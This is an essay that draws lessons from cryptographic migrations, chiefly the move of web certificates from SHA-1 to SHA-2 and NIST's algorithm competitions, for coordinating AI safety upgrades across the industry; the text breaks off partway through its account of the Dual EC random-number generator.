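# Lessons from cryptographic algorithm migrations for coordinating AI safety upgrades across the industry

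## The parties and terms in a cryptographic migration and in an AI safety upgrade

A cryptographic migration replaces one cryptographic algorithm or protocol version with another in every system that uses it. Cryptographic algorithms keep data secret and prove where it came from, and browsers, phones, banks and software updates all depend on them. Thousands of independent organisations run these systems, and none can order the rest to change, so much of the difficulty is coordination. The internet has gone through several migrations since the 1990s and is now in the middle of the largest, a move to algorithms that should withstand quantum computers.

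The companies that build and sell AI face a similar problem. Many safety mechanisms, meaning measures that reduce harm from AI, do little unless most companies adopt them. If half of all image generators leave out a watermark, a viewer who finds no watermark learns little about whether an image was made by AI. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI firms adapt the procedures software firms use to track and fix security flaws. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) draws lessons from the history of internet protocols for the new protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to one another.

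### One web connection

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server first carry out a short exchange under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web connections and proves a website's identity. Many people still call it SSL, the name of its predecessor. Cloudflare's *What happens in a TLS handshake?* describes the steps. The browser sends a list of the TLS versions and sets of algorithms it supports. The server picks from the list and sends back a certificate, a signed file stating which cryptographic key belongs to which website.

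The key in the certificate is a public key, and the bank keeps the matching private key secret. The private key can produce a digital signature on any message, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature but cannot forge one. The server signs the messages exchanged so far, and the browser verifies the signature to confirm that the server holds the bank's private key. Each side also contributes a number from which both compute the same secret. They use that secret to encrypt everything that follows with a fast cipher such as AES.

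None of this works if an attacker can write his own certificate in the bank's name, so browsers rely on a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose certificates they accept. The CA checks who owns the key, then runs the certificate through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fixed-length fingerprint. It signs this fingerprint, rather than the whole file, with its own private key. The browser computes the fingerprint again and checks that the CA's signature matches it.

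A browser also needs a list of CAs to trust. Each major maker of browsers or operating systems keeps its own list, and its rules for inclusion are its root programme. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires CAs to follow the Baseline Requirements, a common rulebook that CAs and browser makers write together in a voluntary body called the CA/Browser Forum. Google may drop a CA that breaks the rules, and people who visit the websites of that CA's customers can then see warnings and error pages. This makes Google a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose refusal shuts a product out of most of its market.

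### Why algorithms wear out

There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some different files must share a fingerprint, which is called a collision. A hash function is safe for signatures only as long as nobody can find a collision. With a fingerprint of *k* bits, random trials find one after roughly 2^(*k*/2) attempts, which is 2^64 for MD5 (128 bits) and 2^80 for SHA-1 (160 bits). Cryptanalysts look for faster methods. They found collisions in MD5 in 2004, and by 2008 an ordinary PC could produce them in seconds.

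Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used this weakness to forge a CA certificate. Every certificate has a field that sets whether its holder may issue certificates to others. The researchers bought an ordinary website certificate, without that permission, from a commercial CA that still signed with MD5. They had crafted their request so that this certificate would have the same MD5 fingerprint as a second one, which the CA never saw and which did have the permission. Since the signature covers only the fingerprint, they could copy it to the second certificate. All the common browsers would accept the forged certificate, so the researchers could have impersonated any secure website.

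Other algorithms weaken for other reasons. DES, a cipher from 1977, had a 56-bit key, and computers eventually became fast enough to try every one. RSA, a widely used public-key algorithm, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, so better factoring methods and faster machines made larger numbers necessary. Quantum computers are a worse problem. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large one could factor efficiently, and his method also breaks the elliptic-curve algorithms that many systems use in place of RSA. *Identifying Research Challenges in Post Quantum Cryptography Migration and Cryptographic Agility* (Ott and Peikert, 2019) explains that ciphers like AES can remain secure with longer keys, and hash functions with longer outputs, but today's public-key algorithms need to be replaced. The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography.

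### Why nobody can switch alone

A TLS connection works only if both ends share an algorithm. The first site to drop an old one loses visitors whose software supports nothing newer, and the first browser to drop it shows errors on sites that worked the day before. Certificate authorities (CAs) have a commercial version of the same problem. When browser makers were trying to get rid of SHA-1, Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, wrote in *Intent to Deprecate* (2014) that a CA refusing to issue SHA-1 certificates would just lose customers to any CA that still issued them. An AI developer whose model declines requests that a rival's model accepts is in much the same position.

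Migrations usually run the old and new algorithms side by side for a while, which keeps everyone connected but leaves the weakness in place. In a downgrade attack, an attacker who can interfere with the opening exchange can force two parties that both support a strong algorithm to use a weak one they have left enabled. A migration is therefore complete only when the old algorithm stops working. Standards bodies call an algorithm deprecated when it is still permitted but discouraged and due to be phased out, and disallowed when it is no longer permitted. Legacy systems, which their owners cannot update or can update only at high cost, delay the date on which an algorithm is disallowed. Designers can make the next migration easier through crypto agility, which means building a system so that its owner can swap an algorithm without a redesign.

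AI already has a small example of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for AI agents to call outside tools. Bucknall and colleagues cite a test in which 96.6% of the MCP servers examined had a flaw in how they registered new clients. The November 2025 version of the protocol switched to another method but kept the flawed one as a fallback so that existing servers would keep working.

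Having a better algorithm available does not ensure its adoption, either. HTTPS, the encrypted form of ordinary web traffic, became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted form by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit its eventual spread to free certificates from a service called Let's Encrypt, browser warnings, and a US government order covering federal websites. Each of these changed the incentives for someone who had been content to wait.

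### The parties, side by side

The roles in a migration of web certificates have rough counterparts in AI.

| Role | Web certificates | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | Standards bodies, the CA/Browser Forum | Standards bodies, industry foundations, regulators |
| Supplies what others build on | Certificate authorities | Developers, who train models |
| Stands between supplier and market | Browser makers | Cloud companies and model hosts |
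| Runs the service | Site operators | Deployers, who put a model to use in a product or organisation |
| Receives the service | Users | Users |

The bodies that write the rules differ more than the table shows. Two matter most in cryptography: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which approves algorithms for federal agencies, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS. Anyone may take part in the IETF, and governments have no formal role there. In AI, MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, where eight top-tier members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each appoint someone to the governing board. Regulators also have a larger role in AI than in cryptography, but according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, the EU's AI Act specifies outcomes without direction on how firms might reach them.

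AI developers correspond fairly well to certificate authorities (CAs), because in both industries a few firms supply many customers. Sleevi found that about a dozen organisations accounted for 92% of the SHA-1 certificates due to expire after the start of 2016, a group small enough for a coordinator to bring together on one call.

Hosts are a weaker match for browser makers. A browser inspects the certificate at every connection, on the user's own machine, and the site cannot bypass the check. A host such as Hugging Face, from which anyone can download models, could at most inspect a model when somebody uploads it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, neither the host nor the developer can recall or update the copies people have made. By contrast, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer overnight, which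 no CA could do for the world's websites.

The user's role differs most between the two cases. In a cryptographic migration, a bank and its customer both want a secure connection, and the attacker is an outsider. In an AI safety upgrade, the customer can be the adversary, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon wants the safety mechanism to fail. Honest users also have different responsibilities. Browser makers choose the algorithm without asking users, while the MCP specification requires users to understand and consent to all access to their data.

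### Three kinds of AI safety mechanism

Whether a lesson from cryptography carries over depends a good deal on how easily an outsider can check the mechanism in question.

Some mechanisms are checkable features, meaning an outsider can test whether a product has them. For example, Google's image models put an invisible watermark called SynthID into the pixels of their pictures, and Google's detector looks for it. This is close to what a browser does when it reads in a certificate which hash function the CA used, a step that needs no judgement or help from the CA. The watermark check is somewhat less reliable, because heavy editing may destroy the watermark, whereas any edit to a certificate invalidates its signature.

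Organisational processes are things a company does, such as submitting to an external audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Cryptography has a direct precedent, since Google expects certificate authorities to undergo audits and to assess themselves every year. But an auditor needs the company's cooperation and judges a period that has already ended.

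Other properties concern how a model behaves. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models to refuse serious help with biological and chemical weapons. An outsider can test this only by trying requests, and a refusal does not rule out that another wording would have worked. The closest equivalent in cryptography is the strength of an algorithm. Nobody has proved that finding collisions in SHA-2, the successor to SHA-1, is infeasible; cryptographers trust it because years of attacks have failed. But SHA-2 is the same function everywhere, so a result about one copy holds for all. AI developers each have different models and replace them every few months, so test results go out of date. People also agree on what a collision is, whereas Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that the same AI output may offend one group and not another, and that opinion shifts over time.

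Much of the evidence from past migrations therefore applies most directly to checkable features, a good part of it to processes, and little of it to behaviour.

### The main migrations

The length of a migration depends on which start and end dates one uses. In the table below, a migration starts in the year the replacement became available and ends on the date a named body stopped accepting the old algorithm or plans to stop. The change in RSA key length brought no new algorithm, so its row starts when NIST set the old minimum. SHA-1 has two end dates because browser makers and NIST set different ones.

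*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Triple DES, which applies the DES cipher three times, was introduced as a stopgap in 1999, two years before AES, and stayed in use until 2024. The move from SHA-1 to SHA-2 ought to have been far easier, since both functions take any input and return a fingerprint, and only the fingerprint's length differs. It still took about ten years from the announcement of SHA-1's deprecation to wide use of SHA-2, according to Rameshan and Messmer (2026) in *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility*. They attribute the delay to the work of finding every program that used SHA-1, then changing, testing and redeploying each one.

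The post-quantum migration has the shortest span in the table and is the hardest, because it replaces all the public-key algorithms at once and the new ones are bulkier. For example, one post-quantum signature scheme has public keys of 1,952 bytes, while a common current scheme needs 32. The 2035 date comes from NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). The plan also gives federal agencies earlier milestones, as reported in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

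| Migration | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES to AES | 2001: NIST standardises AES | 2024: NIST disallows Triple DES | Barker and colleagues |
| MD5 to SHA-1 | 1995: NIST specifies SHA-1 | December 2011: Chrome drops MD5 | NIST; Sleevi |
| SHA-1 to SHA-2 | 2001: NIST introduces SHA-2 | 1 January 2017: date set by Microsoft and Chrome's engineers for web certificates; 31 December 2030: NIST's date for all remaining uses | Sotirov and colleagues; Sleevi; NIST |
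| 1024-bit to 2048-bit RSA | 2000: NIST approves RSA signatures with a 1024-bit minimum | 2013: the minimum rises to 2048 bits | Barker and colleagues |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 to TLS 1.2 and 1.3 | 2008: the IETF publishes TLS 1.2 (TLS 1.3 follows in 2018) | 2021: the IETF formally retires TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | The IETF's published standards |
| Classical to post-quantum public-key algorithms | 2024: NIST publishes the first standards, after a search that began in 2016 | After 2035: NIST disallows the old algorithms | Rameshan and Messmer; Ott and Peikert; EconoTimes |

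## How web certificates moved from SHA-1 to SHA-2

The people who replaced SHA-1 in web certificates argued about it on public mailing lists, so an outsider can follow the migration almost week by week. The first serious attack on SHA-1 came in 2005, but the main browsers didn't stop accepting it until twelve years later, and the industry was still removing leftovers in 2026. The browser engineers who forced the change were reacting to the previous migration, away from MD5, which had gone badly.

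### MD5, the migration Chrome did not want to repeat

Ryan Sleevi posted Chrome's plan for SHA-1 in August 2014 on the mailing lists of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. His post began with the history of MD5. Researchers had shown that MD5 was weak in 1995 and found collisions in 2004, and Sotirov and colleagues obtained a forged CA certificate in 2008. Chrome accepted MD5 until December 2011 and was still one of the first browsers to stop.

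Browsers therefore kept accepting forged certificates for three years after the forgery method was widely known. According to Sleevi, CAs insisted for about five years that they did not need to leave MD5 because they could put random data into each certificate's serial number. This does help, since an attacker has to know in advance exactly what the CA will sign, but it protects only the customers of CAs that do it properly.

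Removing MD5 from Chrome also caused trouble. Google (2014) recalled that enterprises, schools and small businesses lost access to sites because the proxy software they had bought from leading vendors still used MD5. Nobody had tested for the problem or warned them about it, and they had to press the vendors for urgent updates.

In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, malware that spied on computers in Iran. Eric Mill recounts in *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* that its makers had forged a certificate with an MD5 collision, using a method that no public researcher knew. The case shows that attackers may be able to do more than published attacks demonstrate, and Sleevi pointed to it when CAs told him that nobody had broken SHA-1 "at least publicly".

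### Eight years of recommendations

SHA-1 dates from 1995. In 2005 cryptographers published a way to find a collision in about 2^69 steps instead of the 2^80 that random trials need, which is roughly 2,000 times faster. NIST recommended moving away from SHA-1 the same year. By 2012 the number of steps was down to 2^61. Peteroy (2013), in *Security Advisory 2880823*, compared these results with the history of MD5 and judged that SHA-1 was on a similar path.

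His list also includes a fact that supports the other side. Forging a certificate usually takes a harder kind of collision, called chosen-prefix, in which the attacker chooses a different beginning for each of the two files. For MD5, the number of steps this required had fallen to 2^39 by 2009. For SHA-1 in 2012, it still took 2^77.1 steps, only about seven times faster than random trials. In 2013, a CA could cite public research to argue that no one was about to forge a SHA-1 certificate, though the lesson of Flame counted against that argument.

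In November 2011, the CA/Browser Forum adopted the industry's first common rule in its *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011). The rule let CAs keep using SHA-1 until browsers widely supported SHA-256, the member of the SHA-2 family that nearly all certificates now use. It set no deadline and made nobody responsible for deciding when support was wide enough. The Requirements also bound CAs only once browser and operating system makers chose to enforce them.

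NIST told US government agencies to stop making SHA-1 signatures after 31 December 2013. On 23 January 2014, the CA VeriSign issued a new SHA-1 certificate for NIST's own website. Netcraft (2014), a company that surveys the web's servers, pointed this out, and NIST replaced the certificate at once. Netcraft also found that more than 98% of all certificates in use relied on SHA-1, as did 92% of those issued since the start of 2014.

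Microsoft was the first gatekeeper to set its own dates. In November 2013 it announced that CAs in its root programme had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2016 and that Windows would stop accepting them on 1 January 2017. The CA Security Council's *SHA-1 Deprecation, On to SHA-2* passed these dates on to website owners and added that Microsoft would review them in July 2015. Sleevi thought CAs were not taking the plan seriously because this review left so much room for change.

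### Why a SHA-2 certificate did not protect the site that bought it

A bank that replaced its SHA-1 certificate with a SHA-2 one in 2014 could still be impersonated. An attacker who could find SHA-1 collisions could make a second certificate in the bank's name, using a SHA-1 signature copied from a harmless certificate. He could then intercept a customer's connection, perhaps by running a café's wireless network, and present the forgery. The customer's browser would accept it and show a lock, because the signature was valid and came from a CA the browser trusted. The browser would never receive the bank's real certificate and would have no record that it used SHA-2.

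Mill explains that as long as browsers accept SHA-1 certificates from anyone, an attacker can use SHA-1 to forge any site's certificate, including a bank's, whichever algorithm the bank itself uses. Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) also warned that migrated sites were still at risk, and described a worse case in which an attacker who forged a CA's own certificate could issue valid certificates for any site.

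Until browsers rejected SHA-1, a site that switched to SHA-2 paid for the work but was no more secure than one that waited, which explains much of the slow pace. When a browser maker removed support for SHA-1, the change protected all of that browser's users on every site.

Some AI safety mechanisms have a similar structure. If one developer trains its model to refuse help with a dangerous pathogen, a person who wants that help can ask a model that does not refuse, and the first developer's work does little to protect anyone from him. Browsers checked every certificate, so their makers could reject all the forged ones, but nobody is in a position to block that person's requests to the least careful model.

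### Why certificate authorities did not move alone

CAs had little to gain from moving first, and one that did so was, as Sleevi put it, "just giving customers" to its rivals. He backed this with counts from Google's public certificate logs. Of all the certificates that Google had seen between 2012 and 2014, about 14% used SHA-1 and ran past the start of 2016, up from 9.6% a year earlier. Despite years of warnings, the share that used SHA-1 and ran past the start of 2017, when Windows would reject them, had also risen, from 4.13% to 6.2%.

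About a dozen organisations, operating about 17 CAs, issued most of the SHA-1 certificates valid past the start of 2016, and only about seven issued 92% of those valid past the start of 2017. CAs and browser makers discussed the problem in person in February 2014, at a Forum meeting that Google hosted. The minutes, which a CA representative later copied into the Chromium thread, show why the discussion did not settle it.

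Several CAs said they were following their customers, who wanted three-year certificates and, in the words of a participant named Doug, "fear anything but SHA1". Symantec's representative said his company sold a SHA-2 certificate first and provided a SHA-1 one if the customer came back with a problem. Doug also objected that certificates of odd lengths, such as 18 months, were hard to price. Brian Smith of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, worried that if the date slipped, the CAs that had prepared would feel cheated by those that had not. Another participant said nothing would work unless customers felt some pain from SHA-1. The CA/Browser Forum's draft *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot*, which circulated in March, would have capped new SHA-1 certificates at 15 months, with exceptions, but the Forum passed nothing until October.

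A browser maker that acted before its competitors would lose users, much as a CA would lose customers. Mill observes that when a browser blocks a site, the user tends to conclude that the browser is broken and switches to another. Sleevi told the February meeting that people complain to the browser maker or on social media, rather than to the site's owner.

### Chrome's graded warnings

Google accepted that risk. In September 2014, it published a schedule that put Sleevi's August proposal into effect. Chrome would keep opening sites with SHA-1 certificates but mark them with progressively worse symbols in the address bar, depending on how late the certificate expired.

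| Chrome version | Certificate expires January to May 2016 | Expires June to December 2016 | Expires in 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (November 2014) | No change | No change | Lock with a yellow triangle |
| 40 (after the holiday season) | No change | Lock with a yellow triangle | Blank page symbol, as for an unencrypted site |
| 41 (early 2015) | Lock with a yellow triangle | Lock with a yellow triangle | Lock with a red X, and "https" struck through |

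The schedule set no warning for SHA-1 certificates that expired by the end of 2015, so site owners who were not ready could buy a short-lived one and put off the move to SHA-2 for a year. The warnings applied to long-lived certificates because those would cause the damage later. A SHA-1 certificate issued on the last day of 2015 could be valid for 39 months, into 2019, and one issued before April 2015 could be valid for 60. Sleevi wanted to keep a large part of the web from breaking on a single day in 2017, and he wanted owners who waited until the end to know that they were doing so.

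### The argument over the plan

The CAs had a serious technical objection. A collision attack has to happen when a certificate is issued, because the attacker prepares two certificates with the same fingerprint and gets a CA to sign the harmless one. To misuse the signature on an honest certificate, an attacker needs a second-preimage attack, which means finding another file that matches a fingerprint he did not choose. This is far harder, and nobody expected it to be possible against SHA-1 for years. One CA representative therefore argued that Microsoft's ban on new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016 would end the danger by itself, that the old certificates could expire harmlessly by April 2019, and that browsers had no reason to frighten people about them in the meantime.

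Sleevi replied that a browser cannot tell when a CA issued a certificate. Each certificate has a field for the start of its validity, but the CA fills it in, and no rule required it to enter the actual issue date. He said that CAs regularly entered other dates, sometimes for good reasons, such as customers' computers with slow clocks, and sometimes to get around browser checks. A browser that accepted "old" SHA-1 certificates would also accept any new one that a CA had backdated.

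His reply is correct, and the case for it is stronger than the one he made. The forged twin of a certificate contains whatever the forger wrote, including its dates. Someone who obtained a colliding pair in 2015 could have given the forgery a start date in 2013 and an end date years ahead, and a 2016 ban on issuance would not have affected it. The CAs' argument was sound for honest certificates from honest CAs, but browsers need to guard against forged certificates and dishonest CAs.

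The objection about time was stronger. Chrome's plan gave site owners about 12 weeks before the first warnings. A representative of Verizon's certificate business described a bank whose staff replaced its 35,000 certificates over the course of a year. He estimated that, after preparation, the plan would leave them eight weeks to do it, at six times their normal workload. Retailers also freeze changes to their servers from late October to mid-February to protect holiday sales. The CA Security Council represented the seven largest CAs, and its *Google Plans to Deprecate SHA-1 Certificates* (2014) asked Google to show no warnings before Microsoft's date of January 2017. Small firms objected too. One commenter on Google's announcement, who managed other companies' servers, counted more than 40 that needed a new certificate, each of which would take an hour or more.

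Sleevi answered that a site unable to change its certificate in 12 weeks had a bigger security problem than SHA-1. In April 2014, a bug called Heartbleed in widely used encryption software had exposed sites' private keys and forced owners to replace about half a million certificates urgently, and something similar could happen again. The schedule's option of switching to a short-lived SHA-1 certificate also helped owners less than it seemed to, because replacing a long-lived SHA-1 certificate with a short-lived one takes as much work as replacing it with a SHA-2 one, and the owner has to do it again a year later.

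Kirk Hall of the CA Trend Micro disputed how much notice Google had given. Sleevi said that CAs had known since the February meeting. Hall posted the minutes and asked where they stated the policy. The minutes show Sleevi warning that browsers would start to get the message out themselves if the Forum could not agree, but they contain no schedule of warnings, so Hall was right that the dates were new to the CAs. He asked for a six-month delay, and Google refused.

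Symantec pointed to 1024-bit RSA keys, which the industry had retired the year before on an agreed date, without browser warnings or disruption. Sleevi saw that episode differently, since Mozilla had been trying to get rid of those keys for five years. Critics also noticed that Google's own sites still used SHA-1 certificates, which triggered no warning in Chrome because they lasted only three months. Mill defended the practice, arguing that short-lived certificates leave less time for a forgery and force a company to automate their replacement, but it looked like a loophole to people replacing certificates by hand.

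### From warnings to rejection

The Opera browser said within a week that it would copy Chrome's behaviour. In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum (2014) passed Ballot 118, which added Microsoft's issuance deadline to the Baseline Requirements and barred CAs from issuing new SHA-1 certificates for websites starting 1 January 2016. The ballot only advised CAs to stop selling SHA-1 certificates that ran past the start of 2017, and to do so by 16 January 2015. Kelvin Yiu (2014), in *Ballot 118*, noted that Microsoft's policy called for a prohibition, and recalled that the drafter had softened the wording to give some CAs more time. One CA, Japan's Secom, voted against the ballot because half of the country's mobile phones could not have connected to sites with the new certificates.

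The deadline for CAs to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates was nearly extended three months before it took effect. On 2 October 2015, Rick Andrews (2015) proposed in *Ballot 152*, on behalf of Symantec, that CAs could keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016, provided that the certificates all expired by the end of that year. He wrote that a few very large customers had thousands of certificates to replace and could not finish before their year-end freeze. Entrust and Trend Micro endorsed the motion, as did Microsoft, which had set the original deadline.

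Within days, cryptographers estimated in new research that a full SHA-1 collision would take 49 to 78 days on a cluster of 512 graphics processors, and that an attacker could rent equivalent computing power for $75,000 to $120,000. The industry had been using an estimate of $700,000 in 2015, falling to $173,000 in 2018. Thomas Peyrin, one of the researchers, told IDG News Service (2015) that the industry should not "play with fire". On 12 October Symantec and its supporters withdrew the ballot, and the issuance deadline did not change. If the research had come out two months later, CAs might well have had another year to issue SHA-1 certificates.

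The browser makers then considered moving faster. Garron and Benjamin (2015) announced in *An update on SHA-1 certificates in Chrome* that, from early 2016, Chrome would block SHA-1 certificates issued in 2016 or later. It would block all SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2017, and perhaps as early as July 2016. Mozilla was considering the same July date, but neither moved its deadline forward. Chrome's first step relied on the issuance date, which Sleevi had called unreliable. A CA could evade that step by backdating certificates, so only the full block would stop them.

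Mozilla's engineers were cautious because an earlier step against SHA-1, in January 2016, had caused trouble for Firefox users behind network devices that intercept and re-encrypt traffic. According to Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1*, the team tested for this problem before the final removal. In December 2016 it sent users a small add-on that connected to a Mozilla site and reported which certificate arrived. All 2.8 million successful connections had received the genuine certificate, so Mozilla could switch off SHA-1 without cutting users off from Firefox updates. It then did so for a growing sample of users, watching for errors at each stage.

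Chrome was the first browser to drop SHA-1 certificates, in version 56, which reached users at the end of January 2017. Whalley (2016) had announced the removal in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, with an option for companies to keep SHA-1 on private networks until 2019. On 23 February, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published the first SHA-1 collision. The same day, Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) announced that Firefox would reject SHA-1 certificates for all users the next day. Microsoft began to block them in Edge and Internet Explorer only on 9 May, about 11 weeks after the collision and four months later than it had originally planned (Microsoft, 2017).

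| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1992 | 1995 |
| First weakness | 1995 | 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004 | 23 February 2017 |
| Chrome stops accepting it | December 2011 | End of January 2017 |
| Removal relative to the collision | Seven years after | About four weeks before |

In 2014, Google said the web should finish moving off SHA-1 before anyone demonstrated an attack on it. Google met that goal for Chrome's users with a month to spare.

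### What moved the numbers

Nobody measured the whole migration with one method. Netcraft counted certificates, while CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff* reported on scans of the 145,000 most popular encrypted sites. From 2016, the best figures come from Firefox and appear in Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) and in the record of the final rollout.

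| Date | What the count covers | Share using SHA-1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | All certificates in use | More than 98% | Netcraft |
| Autumn 2014 | Encrypted websites | About 90% | Mill |
| May 2015 | All certificates in use | Falls below the SHA-2 share | Netcraft |
| September 2015 | 145,000 most popular encrypted sites | Almost a third | CIO |
| December 2015 | The same sites | About 15% | CIO |
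| May 2016 | Web use, as Firefox measures it | 3.5% | Mozilla |
| October 2016 | Web use, as Firefox measures it | 0.8% | Mozilla |
| Early 2017 | Connections from Firefox 50 | 0.09% | Mozilla |

The top row shows that recommendations had achieved almost nothing: less than 2% of the web used SHA-2 more than two years after the Baseline Requirements recommended the change and a month after NIST's ban took effect. Microsoft had announced its dates three months earlier, and some CAs had started to prepare. The share of SHA-256 certificates had doubled in four months, from a tiny base, and Go Daddy alone had issued more than 61% of the new ones. In *Transitioning to SHA-256*, GlobalSign offered the new certificates from the end of March 2014 and named Microsoft as the company driving the industry's timetable.

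The Heartbleed bug then gave the move to SHA-2 a significant boost, according to Netcraft, because owners had to replace their certificates anyway and many CAs were already issuing SHA-256 ones. The timing was lucky, but the bug helped only because the new certificates were available.

The share of certificates using SHA-1 fell fastest, from about 90% to under half, in the months around Chrome's first warnings. The warnings probably contributed, but the fall also overlapped with the Forum's ballot and the tail end of the response to Heartbleed. The certificates that CAs sold are better evidence of Chrome's influence. About 120,000 of the SHA-1 certificates in use by October 2015 had been issued that year, and only 3,900 of those were valid past the start of 2017, which triggered Chrome's harshest symbol. GlobalSign, whose representative had argued against Chrome's timetable, stopped issuing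 SHA-1 certificates in January 2015, a year before it had to. According to Matthew Prince, in *SHA-1 Deprecation*, other browsers were copying Chrome's approach by the end of 2015.

The warnings had less effect on certificates that owners had already installed. In February 2014, Netcraft counted 256,000 SHA-1 certificates that expired after the start of 2017, and the total was roughly the same in October 2015. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte was using one that was valid until 2020, and Chrome was marking its site as insecure. Owners who could tolerate a red X did not need to replace their certificates until browsers refused to connect.

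From January 2016, site owners could no longer renew certificates with SHA-1, so the old ones gradually expired. Much of the drop in SHA-1 from about 15% of popular sites to under 1% of web use must have come from this, helped by owners knowing that browsers would start rejecting SHA-1 certificates within a few months. The rejection broke very little, but it was the most important step for security, because until then an attacker with a collision could have impersonated any site that had already moved to SHA-2.

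In November 2016, Dark Reading (2016) reported an estimate by the security company Venafi that 35% of websites, some 61 million, still used SHA-1. In February 2017, Information Security Buzz reported Venafi's finding that more than one certificate in five did. Mozilla, using scans of the same internet, found about 300,000 machines with SHA-1 certificates from publicly trusted CAs, many of them back-end payment systems that no browser visits. Venafi probably counted many sites that share a machine, as well as certificates that no browser would have trusted anyway. Still, the unvisited part of the web clearly lagged well behind the popular part, which traffic figures don't show.

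### The last signatures

SHA-1 survived in intermediate certificates, which CAs vouch for with their main certificate and normally use to sign website certificates, and in the signed lists of certificates that CAs have cancelled. The CA/Browser Forum banned it from one kind of status message in 2022. In January 2026 Google's Chrome team proposed the Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) to end the remaining uses, with one exception. All 26 CAs that voted supported it, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. From 15 September 2026, the ballot barred CAs from signing new cancellation lists with SHA-1 and required them to revoke any intermediate certificate that still had a SHA-1 signature. It left SHA-1 in a pair of fields that help software look up which CA issued a certificate, because an older internet standard requires it there.

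## Agreeing on the replacement and on what counts as finished

Microsoft and Google could set dates for dropping SHA-1 because its replacement had existed since 2001 and nobody disputed that it was better. The industry argued only about timing. Before AI companies can upgrade their safety mechanisms together, they have to agree on what to upgrade to and how to tell when a company has finished. Cryptographers have long experience with both problems, including some serious failures.

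### How NIST picks an algorithm

NIST has chosen replacements through three open competitions. Anyone in the world may submit a design, all designs are public, and cryptographers, including rival entrants, spend years trying to break them while NIST narrows the list of candidates.

NIST's *AES Development* describes the competition to replace DES, which set the pattern. In September 1997 NIST asked for a cipher with a published design, free of royalties worldwide, that could use keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. It announced fifteen candidates in 1998 and cut them to five after a conference and a round of public comments. In April 2000 it invited the finalists' designers to another conference to discuss criticisms of their work. Two Belgian cryptographers designed the winner, Rijndael, which NIST published as AES after one more round of comments.

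| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for candidates | September 1997 | November 2007 | December 2016 |
| First round | 15 | 51 of 64 submitted | 69 of 82 submitted |
| Later rounds | 5 | 14, then 5 | 26, then 15 |
| Choice | October 2000 | October 2012 | July 2022 |
| Final standard | November 2001 | August 2015 | August 2024, for three of the four algorithms chosen |

NIST opened the SHA-3 competition as a precaution after attacks on SHA-1 and other hash functions, when cryptographers feared that SHA-2, which has a similar structure, would weaken next. SHA-2 has remained secure, so websites moved to it, and SHA-3 is mainly a backup.

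The post-quantum competition removed weak designs before anyone depended on them. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend. NIST later added HQC, selecting it in March 2025, according to its *PQC Standardization Process*. HQC uses different mathematics from ML-KEM, the main new algorithm for agreeing on a secret key, and could take over if ML-KEM fails.

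NIST also tried to make ML-KEM easy to deploy and test, according to its *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024). Many commenters on the draft wanted to choose among several hash functions inside the algorithm. NIST refused because the extra options "could hinder interoperability and adoption". Others complained that ML-KEM was hard to test because it draws fresh random numbers and so gives a different result each time. NIST split the function into two parts. One draws the random numbers, and the other always returns the same output for the same numbers. A laboratory can now give the second part known numbers and compare the output with a published answer.

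A NIST standard is not enough to put a new algorithm into use on the web. The IETF still has to decide how browsers and servers select the algorithm and format its messages. Algorithms used in certificates also need approval from the CA/Browser Forum and the browser makers. The IETF can forbid an old protocol, but it cannot turn it off on other people's servers.

### Dual EC, the standard nobody should have trusted

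Everyone else in this arrangement relies on NIST's judgement, and in 2013 NIST lost much of that trust. Its June 2006 standard offered four ways to generate random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Encryption keys are random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can decrypt what its users send.

Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. To produce output, it computes *sQ* and releases most of the digits of that point's first coordinate. To update the secret, it computes *sP* and uses that point's first coordinate as the next *s*.

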